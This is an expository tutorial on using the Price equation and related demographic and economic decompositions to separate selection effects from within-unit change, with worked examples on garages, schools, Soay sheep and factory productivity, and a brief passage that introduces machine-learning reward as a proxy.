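# Using the Price equation to separate selection effects from within-unit change

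## How an average can change when its members do not

The Price equation is an algebraic identity that splits the change in an average into two parts. One part comes from members counting for more or less in the average, and the other comes from changes in the members themselves. George Price presented the equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) as an application of a new mathematical treatment of selection in general. Geneticists used it first, but it is not specific to genes, and demographers and economists independently reached closely related formulas.

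Suppose a town has three garages, Abbey, Bridge and Castle, and a consumer group asks all their customers whether they are satisfied. In the first year, 60% of Abbey's customers say yes, 70% of Bridge's and 80% of Castle's. A year later, each garage gets the same percentage again, but three quarters of Abbey's customers have switched to the other two garages after reading the figures. Average satisfaction across the town has therefore risen from 69% to 74%, even though no garage has improved.

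| | Part of the town's trade, year 1 | Part of the town's trade, year 2 | Satisfied at collection | Repair still sound after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbey | 40% | 10% | 60% | 58% |
| Bridge | 30% | 40% | 70% | 66% |
| Castle | 30% | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Town average, year 1 | | | 69% | 61.6% |
| Town average, year 2 | | | 74% | 63.2% |

Someone who saw only the two town averages for satisfaction would probably conclude that the garages had improved. If Abbey had closed and its remaining customers had split evenly between the other two, the average would have reached 75.5%, again with no change in how any garage treated its customers.

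Price (1970) gave an example of this kind when he explained that his equation also applies outside genetics. If students' chance of passing a course varies with IQ, those who complete it will have a different mean IQ from those who entered, even though no student's IQ has changed, and the equation gives the difference. He added that a longer form of the equation covers the case where IQs do change during the course. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971 and published twenty years after Price's death, starts with a row of flasks that hold the same kind of solution at different strengths. Someone pours a lot from the strong flasks and only a little from the weak ones, each into its own beaker. Mixing the beakers together gives a stronger solution than mixing the original flasks would have, although the liquid in each beaker is exactly as strong as the liquid in the flask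 it came from.

### Units, shares and proxies

A *unit* is whatever we count as a single member of the population. In the town, the units are garages, though we could equally have counted mechanics or individual repairs. A unit's *share*, written q, is its weight in the average, and the shares of all the units add up to 1. *Relative fitness*, written w, is a unit's later share divided by its earlier share. Abbey's share falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so its relative fitness is 0.25, while Bridge's is about 1.33 and Castle's about 1.67. The average relative fitness, weighted by the first year's shares, is always exactly 1 because any share that some units gain is lost by others.

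The term "fitness" comes from biology and implies no merit. A garage would have high relative fitness if its rivals burned down, for example. Relative fitness also differs slightly from the selection coefficient, which is Price's name for the quantity in his flask example, the amount of a thing after selection divided by the amount before. If the town's trade doubled and every garage's trade doubled with it, all three selection coefficients would be 2, but all three relative fitnesses would be 1 because the garages' shares would not have changed, and only the shares matter in explaining an average.

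A change in the average is the sum of a *selection term*, which comes from shifting shares, and a *within-unit term*, which comes from changes in the units' own values. Biologists call the second the transmission term because in their work it records how offspring differ from their parents. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, writes total change as selection plus transmission. In many of his examples the two oppose each other, as when mutation keeps adding harmful gene variants to a population while selection keeps removing them. An average can therefore stay the same while two large changes cancel out. In the town, only the shares changed, so the whole rise of five points is selection.

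The consumer group would presumably rather know whether the repairs were good. Satisfaction at collection is a *proxy*, the quantity that people measure and then reward or select on. Drivers in the town use it to choose their garage. The *target* is the quantity they want the proxy to stand for, here the percentage of customers whose repair is still sound three months later. The *proxy gap* is the proxy minus the target, with both on the same scale. It is 18 points at Castle (80 minus 62), 2 at Abbey and 4 at Bridge.

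Castle already had a comfortable waiting room and a charming receptionist before anyone ran a survey. As more drivers chose Castle, the town's gap between satisfaction and sound repairs grew from 7.4 points to 10.8. Drivers did benefit, because the percentage of sound repairs rose by 1.6 points, but that was about a third of the rise in satisfaction.

*Agentless proxy degradation* is a widening of the proxy gap that happens without anyone trying to score better on the measure. This happened in the town, where drivers wanted a good garage and Castle went on mending cars and being pleasant, yet satisfaction became a worse guide to repairs. *Gaming* means changing what a unit does, or which members get counted, because one expects the measure to reward it. Castle would be gaming if it started offering a free car wash to everyone who ticked "satisfied".

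A measure can go bad through an ordinary mechanism, without anyone trying to distort it. Price's illustration was a prospector who picks mineral samples by their visible gold. If silver tends to occur in the same rock, he also comes home with extra silver, without having looked for it or being able to recognise it. Similarly, the town's drivers picked garages by satisfaction. Good repairs and a good receptionist are both correlated with satisfaction, so the drivers ended up with more of each.

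### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide to what it stood for once people use it to steer or reward. The popular wording is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. "Target" there means the number people aim at, which is called the proxy above, so the two uses of "target" are easy to confuse.

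The law describes an outcome but not how it comes about. An average gap can widen because units changed what they do or because units with a large gap came to make up more of the average. Anyone repairing the measure needs to know which happened, since a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

If the cause is the free car wash, the consumer group can audit the garages, penalise the ones that pay for answers, or ask the question by post a few weeks later, when no receptionist is standing by. It can also lower the stakes by giving the figures less prominence. If the cause is only that drivers moved, an auditor would find that nothing about Castle had changed since before the survey existed, and penalties would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Publishing the three-month figures alongside the satisfaction figures, or in place of them, would help by changing the quantity that drivers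 select on. This remedy is weaker against gaming, because a garage that was willing to buy good answers to one question will probably look for a way to influence the next.

Turnover can also result from gaming, however. If the local trade association dropped Abbey from the published average to make the town look better, the shares would shift much as they do when a garage closes for lack of customers. Price deliberately defined selection so that it covers both cases. He wanted a "physical rather than psychological" definition, modelled on the engineer Ralph Hartley's 1928 definition of information, which left out what messages mean. Selection in Price's sense is any process in which the amounts that come through are non-randomly related to the property of interest. A natural force can produce that relation, and so can a buyer's taste or a calculated decision. This generality lets one equation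 cover crystals, genes and firms, but it also means that we cannot infer anyone's motives from the size of a selection term alone.

### Where the split comes from

Demographers needed to separate the effect of a population's makeup from the effect of the rates within its groups when they compared death rates. The crude death rate of a place is its deaths divided by its population, so a town full of pensioners will have a high rate even if its residents are healthier at every age than people elsewhere. Statisticians had long dealt with this by standardization, which calculates what the rates would be if both places had the same mix of ages. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a procedure that divides the difference between two rates into a part due to the composition of the two populations and a part due to the rates within each group.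 Here the units are the age groups, and each group's share is the fraction of people in it.

According to *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta's method* (Li, 2017), Kitagawa first used her technique to compare rates of job mobility in two cities, separating the effects of migrant status and time spent in the labour force. Later writers usually describe it as a split of death rates, and *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) gives the difference between two death rates as an example of the questions it addressed. Demographers have since applied the idea to change over time as well as to differences between places. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas-Romo) applies it to the crude death rates of Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and to the average age at childbearing in several countries.

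Price approached the problem from genetics, apparently without knowing of this work. His 1970 paper is a short note in *Nature* about how the frequency of a gene changes from one generation to the next. Its main result is that the change due to selection depends on the covariance between how many offspring individuals have and how much of the gene they carry. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The note also contains the longer form, which adds a second term for differences between parents and the genes they pass on. Price was surprised that nobody had recognised such a simple relation. He thought this was because geneticists had worked mostly on species with two copies of each gene, where the covariance takes a form so simple that it is easy to miss. A 1972 paper extended the mathematics, and biologists later used it to study selection between groups as well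 as between individuals.

Economists have two versions of this decomposition. In 1973 Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca separately published a method for dividing the wage gap between two groups into a part that reflects differences in characteristics such as education and a part that reflects differences in how much those characteristics pay. The second version, which is closer to the garage example, dates from the 1990s, when economists began using records of individual factories to study productivity. They asked how much of an industry's productivity growth came from factories improving and how much came from efficient factories expanding while weak ones shrank or closed. Because factories open and close all the time, they also had to account for those that existed at only one of the two dates.

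Frank (2026), in *Fisher's fundamental theorem and regression in causal analysis*, derives Price's equation, the wage decomposition and Kitagawa's split from a single rule for how a product of two quantities changes when both change. Frank weights the second part of Kitagawa's split by the later composition, as in Price's equation, whereas the two-part formula that Oaxaca and Sierminska reproduce from Kitagawa's paper uses the average of the two populations as the weight in both parts. The parts add up to the same total either way, but the size of each can differ, so two analysts with the same data may report different splits without either making an arithmetic error.

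Researchers in different fields also focus on different parts of the decomposition. The geneticist R. A. Fisher, whose theorem Frank treats as another instance of the rule, cared about the part due to selection and regarded the rest as changed circumstances. Economists who study wages often care most about the other part, because it may reflect discrimination. Demographers tend to use both. Someone trying to find out why a proxy has drifted from its target also needs both, since either part could contain the cause.

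### Terms from machine learning

The population can also consist of artificial intelligence systems or the outputs of one such system, which requires a few more terms. A *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure has adjusted to fit data. One execution of that procedure is a *training run*, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the model that engineers save during the run. A *completion* is the text a language model produces in response to a piece of text; the same input can lead to many different completions, some more probable than others. A *reward* is a number that scores a completion, and it may come from a person's rating, another model, or a program that checks the answer. *Reinforcement learning* is training that adjusts the model to make high-reward completions more probable and low-reward ones less probable. The reward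 is a proxy, as satisfaction at collection was for the garages, and the target is whatever the developers wanted the completions to be like.

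## Computing the selection term and the within-unit term

To split a change in an average, we need each unit's share and value at an earlier and a later date. We write q and z for a unit's earlier share and value, and q′ and z′ for the later ones. Δ means later minus earlier, so Δq = q′ − q. Σ means the sum over all units, and a bar means the average weighted by share. The earlier average is then z̄ = Σ q z, and the later one is z̄′ = Σ q′z′.

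### Deriving the equation

The change in the average is

Δz̄ = Σ q′z′ − Σ q z

We now bring in an average that usually describes no real population, Σ q′z, which combines the later shares with the earlier values. It is what the average would have become if the shares had moved as they did and every unit had stayed as it was. Adding it and taking it away again leaves the total unchanged:

Δz̄ = (Σ q′z − Σ q z) + (Σ q′z′ − Σ q′z)

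Inside the left-hand bracket only the shares differ, and inside the right-hand bracket only the values differ. Taking out what the sums have in common gives

Δz̄ = Σ (Δq) z + Σ q′(Δz)

The sum containing Δq is the selection term, and the sum containing Δz is the within-unit term. The two terms add up to the total change for any figures, because these steps don't depend on why the shares moved or how the values are spread. The steps assume, however, that every unit exists on both dates.

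Biologists usually write the same thing with a covariance. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, the published version of his article on Fisher's theorem, gets there with two substitutions. Relative fitness w is q′/q, so q′ = qw and Δq = q(w − 1). The selection term becomes

Σ (Δq) z = Σ q(w − 1)z = Σ q w z − Σ q z

Let E stand for an average that uses the earlier shares as weights. The right-hand side is then E(wz) − E(z). By definition the covariance of w and z is E(wz) − E(w)E(z), and since E(w) is always 1, the two expressions are equal. In the within-unit term, putting qw in place of q′ gives Σ q w Δz, which is E(wΔz). Therefore

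Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance is positive if units with high starting values tended to gain share, and negative if they tended to lose it. The equation gives the same two numbers whether it is written with sums or with a covariance. The sums are easier to compute, but the covariance shows more clearly what selection depends on.

Biologists also tend to count descendants rather than shares. Call that count W, or absolute fitness. For a school, W could be its later number of pupils divided by its earlier number. The average W̄ is 1 only if the whole population stays the same size, and relative fitness is W/W̄. Substituting this for w gives the form with division by mean fitness:

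Δz̄ = Cov(W, z)/W̄ + E(WΔz)/W̄

Okasha and Otsuka use this form in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. They point out that fitness appears in both terms, so weakening selection would generally change the within-unit term too, and we need further assumptions to interpret either term as the effect of a cause.

### Four schools

Suppose four schools, A to D, each teach a quarter of a town's pupils. Parents see each school's average score on a public test, which is the proxy. The target is what pupils have actually learned, which auditors measure with a different exam marked on the same 0-to-100 scale. The figures are made up so that the schools with the best test scores have the worst learning.

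| | Score (proxy) | Audited learning (target) | Proxy gap | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 (case 1) | Relative fitness w (case 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 66 | −16 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 60 | 62 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 70 | 58 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| D | 80 | 54 | 26 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Average, year 1 | 65 | 60 | 5 | | | |
| Average, year 2 | 70 | 58 | 12 | | | |

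In case 1, pupils move towards the schools with high scores, and the schools themselves do not change. The shares change by −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. Multiplying these by the scores gives −7.5, −3, +3.5 and +12, which add up to 5. The same sum for learning is −9.9 − 3.1 + 2.9 + 8.1, or −2. Every Δz is zero, so the within-unit terms are zero.

In case 2, each school keeps its quarter of the pupils, so every w is 1. Because w doesn't vary, its covariance with score and learning is zero, and so are the selection terms. Every school's score rises by 5 and its learning falls by 2, so the within-unit terms are +5 for score and −2 for learning.

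| | Total change | Selection term | Within-unit term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, score | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Case 1, learning | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Case 1, gap | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Case 2, score | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Case 2, learning | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Case 2, gap | +7 | 0 | +7 |

Someone who had only the town's averages could not tell the two cases apart, because in both the average score rises from 65 to 70 and average learning falls from 60 to 58.

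The covariance gives the same answer for case 1 if we divide by the number of units. Multiplying each school's w minus 1 by its score minus 65 gives 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. Many spreadsheets and statistics packages offer a sample covariance, which divides by one less than the number of units and would give 6.67. If the starting shares are unequal, we also need to weight each product by its school's starting share. Forgetting to divide by mean fitness also gives the wrong result. If the schools began with 100 pupils each and ended with 60, 120, 180 and 240, the shares would be those of case 1, but the average W would be 1.5 and Cov(W, z) would be 7.5.

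Real data usually mix the two cases. Suppose the shares move as in case 1 and school D also raises its score by 5. The average score goes up by 7, of which 5 is selection and 2 is within-unit change. D's improvement adds 2 to the average because 40% of pupils attend D by the second year. Weighted by D's old share, it would add 1.25. Other conventions weight the two parts differently.

The selection term depends on how strongly shares respond to the value and on how much the units differ to begin with. In his article on selection and transmission, Frank writes it as the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. In case 1, relative fitness is 0.04 higher for each extra point of score, and the variance of the scores is 125, so the selection term is 0.04 × 125 = 5. If the scores had been half as far apart and parents had responded to each point as before, the variance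 would have been a quarter as large and selection would have raised the average by only 1.25. So even if parents care a great deal about scores, their choices will barely change the average when all the schools score about the same.

This also explains why learning fell in case 1 although no parent could see it. Across the four schools, each extra point of score goes with 0.4 points less learning. Selection raised the average score by 5 points, so it lowered average learning by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points. This shortcut is exact here because the four schools lie on a straight line. If they didn't, we would compute the covariance of w with learning directly.

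### Splitting the proxy gap

The z in the equation can be any number that we can attach to a unit. Frank mentions squared deviations from an average, for example, which turn the equation into an account of how a variance changes. We can therefore use each unit's proxy gap, G:

ΔḠ = Cov(w, G) + E(wΔG)

For case 1, multiplying each school's gap by its change in share gives 2.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 3.9, which add up to the 7 points in the table. Subtracting the target's selection term from the proxy's gives the same result, 5 − (−2) = 7. The two methods always agree because the covariance of w with a difference is the difference of the two covariances. The gap's within-unit term is likewise the proxy's within-unit term minus the target's.

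The proxy and the target have to be on the same scale before we subtract one from the other. If the test had been marked out of 200, both terms in the split of the score would have doubled, while those for learning would have stayed the same. The gap between score and learning would then have mixed two units, so its size would have been meaningless. When no common scale is available, it is safer to report the two splits side by side.

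A harder requirement is that someone must measure the target for each unit. Suppose the town knows every school's score and roll in both years, and they are those of case 1, but the auditors publish only the town's average learning, 60 and then 58. The gap widened by 7, and the score's 5 points were all selection. But the missing 2 points could have arisen in at least two ways:

- Learning was 66, 62, 58 and 54 at the four schools in both years. Then the whole 7 points are selection, as in case 1.
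- Learning was 60 at every school in the first year and 58 at every school in the second. Moving pupils between schools could not have changed average learning at all, so the gap's selection term is 5 and its within-unit term is 2.

Both histories have the same scores, rolls and town averages. In the second, something went wrong inside every school, but the published figures would not show it.

Only the first audit has to cover every school, because the selection term uses the starting values and the shares on both dates. In the second year, auditors can estimate the new average from a random sample of pupils across the whole town. Subtracting the selection term from the total change then gives the within-unit term. This is cheaper than a second full audit, but it does not show which schools changed. An audit that begins only after people notice a problem is too late for this version of the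 split, because nobody will have recorded how much pupils at each school were learning before the shares moved.

### The same algebra in demography and economics

In symbols, the rule from which Frank derives the Price, Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder splits is this: if a quantity is the product of b and x, and both change, then

Δ(bx) = (b + Δb)(x + Δx) − bx = bΔx + x′Δb

Suppose a bakery sold 10 loaves at £2 and now sells 12 at £3, so its takings have risen from £20 to £36. The two extra loaves at the old price account for £4 of the rise, and the extra pound on each of the 12 loaves accounts for £12. That £12 includes £2 from the extra pound on the two extra loaves, which depends on both changes. This rule counts the £2 as part of the price change because it multiplies Δb by the later x. When the changes are tiny, this overlap is negligible and the rule becomes the ordinary product rule of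 calculus, but the overlap can matter a good deal between two surveys a year apart.

An average is a sum of such products, one for each unit, where x is the unit's share and b is its value. Applying the rule to each product and adding the results gives the Price equation.

For Kitagawa's problem, x is the fraction of people in each age group and b is the death rate in that group. Suppose 80% of one town's people are young and 20% are old, with yearly death rates of 2 and 50 per thousand. A second town is 60% young and 40% old, with death rates of 1 and 45. The crude rates are 11.6 and 18.6 per thousand, a difference of 7. The difference in age mix, weighted by the first town's death rates, contributes +9.6. The difference in death rates, weighted by the second town's age mix, contributes −2.6. Both age groups have lower death rates in the second town, and its crude rate is higher only because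 more of its people are old.

The wage decomposition starts with a regression, which here means fitting an equation that predicts income from characteristics such as years of schooling. Each characteristic has a coefficient, the extra income that goes with one more unit of it. The errors of a fitted regression average out to zero, so a group's average income equals its average characteristics multiplied by their coefficients and added up. That is again a sum of products, and the difference between two groups is

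Δz̄ = Σ b(Δx̄) + Σ x̄′(Δb)

Suppose people in one group average 14 years of schooling, and each year goes with £2,000 of income on top of a base of £10,000. Their average income is £38,000. A second group has the same base but averages 12 years of schooling, and each year goes with £1,500, so its average income is £28,000. The two fewer years of schooling, valued at the first group's £2,000 per year, account for £4,000 of the £10,000 gap. The other £6,000 comes from the lower return, which is £500 less for each of the 12 years. Any difference in the base would count in the same part as the lower return, because the base is also a coefficient.

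Kitagawa's split is the special case in which each characteristic is a yes-or-no variable for membership in a particular age group. The variable's average is the group's share of the population, and its coefficient is the group's death rate.

Economists look for discrimination in the £6,000, but it also includes the effect of anything the regression left out that differs between the groups, such as experience.

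The selection part of Fisher's split, unlike its counterparts above, never lowers the average, because that average is mean fitness itself. His x̄ are the frequencies of gene variants, written here as p, and each b is the average effect of a variant on fitness. Selection contributes Σ b(Δp). With mean fitness set to 1, each Δp equals the covariance between fitness and carrying that variant. Multiplying each Δp by its b and summing gives the covariance between an individual's fitness and the fitness that its genes predict. The part of fitness that genes do not predict is uncorrelated with the part that they do, so this covariance equals the variance of the predicted part, which cannot be negative.

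Mean fitness can still fall, because the other part of the split contains every change in the effects. Fisher protested in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness as a whole. Frank compares Fisher's approach to studying gravity separately from the path of a falling body, which also depends on friction and on where the body started. Price and the geneticist Warren Ewens understood Fisher's aim but disagreed with him about which changes should count as natural selection, a question of definition that algebra cannot settle.

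### The shrinking sheep of St Kilda

In the school example, one of the two terms was zero in each case. Among the wild Soay sheep of St Kilda, an archipelago off north-west Scotland, both terms are large and have opposite signs.

Biologists have followed individual sheep on Hirta, the largest island of St Kilda, since 1985. They tag and weigh most lambs soon after birth, then catch and measure the sheep again each August. The sheep became lighter over the years, even though heavier sheep are more likely to survive the winter and weight is partly inherited. Ozgul, Tuljapurkar and colleagues (2009), in *The Dynamics of Phenotypic Change and the Shrinking Sheep of St. Kilda*, used the August weights of females over about twenty years to find out why. Average weight had fallen by 90 g a year among lambs, 170 g among yearlings, 120 g among adults aged two to six, and 80 g among older sheep. Their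 hind legs had also become shorter, which suggests that the sheep were smaller and not just thinner.

Applying the equation to animals that live for several years requires deciding what later value to give a ewe that survives and also has a lamb. *Dynamical BLUP modeling of reaction norm evolution* uses the average over the ewe and her descendants. Suppose a ewe weighs 24 kg in two successive Augusts and has a daughter who weighs 13 kg in the second. In the later population, the ewe counts as two sheep with an average weight of 18.5 kg, so her change in value is −5.5 kg, even though she has not lost any weight.

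Ozgul and colleagues used a longer form of the Price equation that Tim Coulson and Shripad Tuljapurkar had derived for populations of mixed ages. It separates survival from reproduction and compares sheep of the same age before comparing age classes. Two of its terms arise from differences between age classes in survival and in births, as Coulson, Tuljapurkar and Childs (2010) explain in *Using evolutionary demography to link life history theory*. If each sheep is a unit, those two terms also belong to selection, because they reflect which sheep came to make up more of the population.

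| What changed average weight | Grams per year | Part of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Age classes had different birth rates | +659 | Selection |
| Age classes had different survival rates | +251 | Selection |
| Heavier sheep survived better than others of their age | +153 | Selection |
| Heavier sheep had more lambs than others of their age | +32 | Selection |
| Survivors grew | +1,056 | Within-unit |
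| Offspring weighed less than their mothers | −2,220 | Within-unit |
| Litter size varied with that difference in weight | −12 (by subtraction) | Within-unit |
| Net change | −81 | |

On this count, the selection term is +1,095 g a year and the within-unit term is −1,176 g a year. They sum to −81 g a year, the small decline that puzzled biologists.

Ozgul and colleagues use "selection" only for the two comparisons between sheep of the same age, which add up to 185 g. This narrower meaning suits their question of whether the sheep were evolving. If a ewe leaves more lambs because she is five years old rather than one, that is little evidence about whether a heavier type of sheep does better. Accounting for the full change in the average requires including all four selection terms.

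The figure for offspring is large and negative mostly because a lamb in its first August weighs far less than a grown ewe. To see whether selection was having any lasting effect, the researchers compared daughters with their mothers at the same age and found that daughters weighed about 150 g less in their first August. That would cancel most of the 185 g, leaving at most 35 g a year as a response to selection. The difference seems to arise because ewes under about four, which are still growing, give birth to daughters lighter than they themselves were at birth. In Imperial College London's *Climate change and the mystery of the shrinking sheep* (2009), Coulson called this the "young mum effect" and said that it explained why the sheep had not become bigger, but not why they had shrunk.

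To explain the shrinking, the researchers looked for terms that had changed over the years. Growth between a sheep's first and second August had slowed by an average of 93 g a year, and faster growth in the following year made up only part of the loss. They traced the slowdown to milder winters and a more crowded island. Grass grew for longer, so small, slow-growing lambs that would once have died now survived. These lambs lowered the average growth rate and added to the crowding, which slowed growth further.

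Growth is counted in the within-unit term, but it slowed partly because different lambs were surviving. The within-unit term averages the changes of the surviving units, so it can change from year to year even if each kind of lamb grows exactly as before. A fall in this term therefore does not by itself show that any individual sheep would have grown better in earlier years.

The researchers describe their decomposition as exact, which is true algebraically. But the average weights they reconstructed from its terms did not quite match the observed ones, because several terms require the same animal's weight in successive Augusts and some sheep were not caught. Any decomposition that follows individual units will have this problem if some measurements are missing.

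They also asked which terms explained the year-to-year variation. Changes in age structure and growth accounted for 88% of it, and selection among sheep of the same age for 5.8%. The same team later found something similar in yellow-bellied marmots, which had become heavier. According to the review *Climate warming and Bergmann's rule through time*, growth rates explained 52% of the change in the marmots' size and selection only 3%.

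Later work suggests that selection on the sheep did have some effect. Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues (2022), in *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, estimated breeding values, meaning the part of each animal's weight that can be predicted from its genes. They estimated the effects of about 36,000 genetic markers from 1,168 sheep with known adult weights, then used those effects to predict breeding values for another 5,627 sheep without recorded adult weights. Adult weight fell by an average of 67 g a year over the whole study, but breeding values rose by about 11 g a year between 1990 and 2015. An earlier claim of such a rise had lost its statistical significance when other researchers allowed properly for uncertainty in the estimates. Ten more years of data give the rise better support, although Hunter and colleagues could not rule out that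 chance alone had caused the genetic change. A rise of 11 g is within the 2009 limit of 35 g, and it would mean that the sheep were slowly evolving to be heavier while their actual weight fell.

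## Accounting for units that enter or leave

The standard Price equation can account for schools that close but not for schools that open. Suppose school A closes and its pupils spread evenly over B, C and D, which go on scoring 60, 70 and 80. A's later share of pupils is 0, so its relative fitness is 0. Each of the other three goes from a quarter of the pupils to a third, so its relative fitness is 4/3. The town's average rises from 65 to 70, and Cov(w, z) is 5, equal to the whole rise. A has no later score, but the equation doesn't need one because the within-unit term multiplies each school's change by w, which is 0 for A.

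A school that opens between the two dates has an earlier share of 0, so we cannot divide its later share by its earlier one. It also has no earlier score, so its Δz is undefined. Biologists therefore say that the equation holds for a closed population, one in which every later member comes from an earlier one. Rice (2020), in *Universal rules for the interaction of selection and transmission in evolution*, calls this the only simplifying assumption needed. Immigrants break this assumption, as do newly invented ideas in a population of ideas.

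Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, published a broader equation that covers migration and includes Price's as a special case. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), Frank gives an extended version that sets the newcomers apart. Let p be the fraction of the later population that has no predecessor, and z̄* the average value of that fraction. Then

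Δz̄ = p(z̄* − z̄) + (1 − p)[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)]

where the square brackets hold the ordinary Price equation, applied to everyone who does have a predecessor.

Suppose A closes and a new school, E, opens with a quarter of the pupils and a score of 74, while B, C and D keep a quarter each. The average rises from 65 to 71. E contributes 0.25 × (74 − 65) = 2.25 to this rise. Without E, A's closure would raise the average by 5, as before. B, C and D have three quarters of the pupils, so the closure contributes 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. The two contributions add up to the full rise of 6.

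The formula attributes 2.25 points to E because it compares E with the town's old average of 65. Compared with the schools it joined, which average 70, E adds only 1 point. Economists who study productivity have faced this choice for decades, and they have used different baselines.

### Five formulas and their baselines

Entry and exit matter a great deal in data on American manufacturing. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, report that factories that closed within a ten-year period had employed 28% of manufacturing workers at its start, and factories that opened during it employed 26% at its end. Over a single year, the figures were 2% and 1%.

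In the formulas below, Σₛ is a sum over survivors (units present on both dates), Σₙ is a sum over newcomers, and Σₓ is a sum over units that left. Economists usually call the selection term the *between* or *reallocation* term.

**Baily-Hulten-Campbell.** Martin Baily, Charles Hulten and David Campbell published the earliest of the five in 1992. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, write it as

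Δz̄ = Σₛ q(Δz) + Σₛ (Δq)z′ + Σₙ q′z′ − Σₓ qz

The formula uses a baseline of zero, so a newcomer contributes its share times its whole score. Entry therefore always counts as a gain and exit as a loss. In the example, E contributes +18.5 and A contributes −12.5. The net figure of 6 is right, but only because E is the same size as A was. Foster and colleagues point out that the formula can show change where there is none. If every school scores 70 on both dates, and newcomers have 30% of the pupils where leavers had 10%, then net entry is +14 and reallocation is −14.

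**Griliches-Regev.** Because shares sum to 1, we can subtract any fixed number from every score without affecting the total change. Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev, who studied Israeli industry, used the midpoint between the two overall averages, written here as M. With q̂ and ẑ for a unit's own average share and value over the two dates, their formula is

Δz̄ = Σₛ q̂(Δz) + Σₛ (Δq)(ẑ − M) + Σₙ q′(z′ − M) − Σₓ q(z − M)

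**Foster-Haltiwanger-Krizan (FHK).** Here the baseline is the starting average, z̄:

Δz̄ = Σₛ q(Δz) + Σₛ (Δq)(z − z̄) + Σₛ (Δq)(Δz) + Σₙ q′(z′ − z̄) − Σₓ q(z − z̄)

The sum of (Δq)(Δz), called the *cross term*, is positive when the units that improve also tend to gain share. The newcomers' part of this formula equals p(z̄* − z̄) in the extended Price equation.

**Olley-Pakes.** Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes, in a 1996 article on the telecommunications industry, did not follow individual units at all. They split the average at each date, using the unweighted mean u, in which each of the n units counts equally:

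z̄ = u + Σ (q − 1/n)(z − u)

The sum on the right is large when larger units tend to have higher values. Economists call it a covariance, although it is not divided by n. The change in the average is the change in u plus the change in this covariance. Each unit is compared with the mean at its own date, and the formula has no separate terms for entry and exit.

**Melitz-Polanec.** Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec added that place. Write z̄ₛ, z̄ₙ and z̄ₓ for the averages of survivors, newcomers and leavers, each weighted by shares within the group, and Qₙ′ and Qₓ for the total shares of newcomers and leavers. Then

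Δz̄ = (z̄ₛ′ − z̄ₛ) + Qₙ′(z̄ₙ′ − z̄ₛ′) + Qₓ(z̄ₛ − z̄ₓ)

They then apply the Olley-Pakes split to the first bracket. Newcomers are compared with the survivors' average at the later date, and leavers with the survivors' average at the earlier date.

### The same schools under each formula

The third case shows how the formulas treat survivors. The shares move as in case 1, to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while C's score rises by 2 points and D's by 6. The average goes from 65 to 73.

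| Case 3, total +8 | Within | Reallocation | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 3 | 5 | |
| FHK | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Griliches-Regev | 2.5 | 5.5 | |
| Baily-Hulten-Campbell | 2 | 6 | |
| Olley-Pakes | 2 | 6 | |

The methods differ only in how they treat the cross term. C gained 0.05 of the pupils and 2 points of score, and D gained 0.15 of the pupils and 6 points, so the cross term is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. It is the same kind of overlap as the bakery's extra pound on its extra loaves. Price counts it as within-unit change, Baily-Hulten-Campbell count it as reallocation, Griliches and Regev give half to each, and FHK report it separately. Some economists also write the Baily-Hulten-Campbell formula with a separate cross term, so it helps to check which version a study used.

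Olley-Pakes agrees with Baily-Hulten-Campbell here only because the schools started out equal in size. Suppose instead that the shares were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on both dates and D alone improved by 6. The average would rise by 2.4, all of it within-unit change under every formula that tracks individual schools. Under Olley-Pakes, the unweighted mean would rise by 1.5, and the covariance would rise by 0.9 because the biggest school increased its lead, even though no pupil had moved.

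When A closes and E opens, the three survivors keep the same scores and shares, so the formulas differ only in how they divide 6 points between entry and exit.

| A closes, E opens, total +6 | Baseline | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHK | 65 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Griliches-Regev | 68 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Melitz-Polanec | 70 | 1 | 5 |

In the Melitz-Polanec decomposition, the exit term of 5 is the rise in the average from 65 to 70 when A closes and the other three schools stay as they are. The entry term of 1 is the further rise to 71 when E is added. The plain Olley-Pakes split would show the unweighted mean rising by 6 and no change in the covariance. A reader might conclude from this that the typical school had improved, even though no school had.

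All of these formulas also work on the proxy gap. Suppose auditors find that learning at E is 52, so its gap is 22. The town's average gap then rises from 5 to 14.5. The three survivors have an average gap of 12, and A's gap was −16. By Melitz-Polanec, the closure of A therefore contributes 0.25 × 28 = 7 and the arrival of E contributes 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Most of the increase came from losing a school where learning was higher than the test score. An audit at the starting date could not have included E, so auditors have to measure the target at each newcomer after it arrives.

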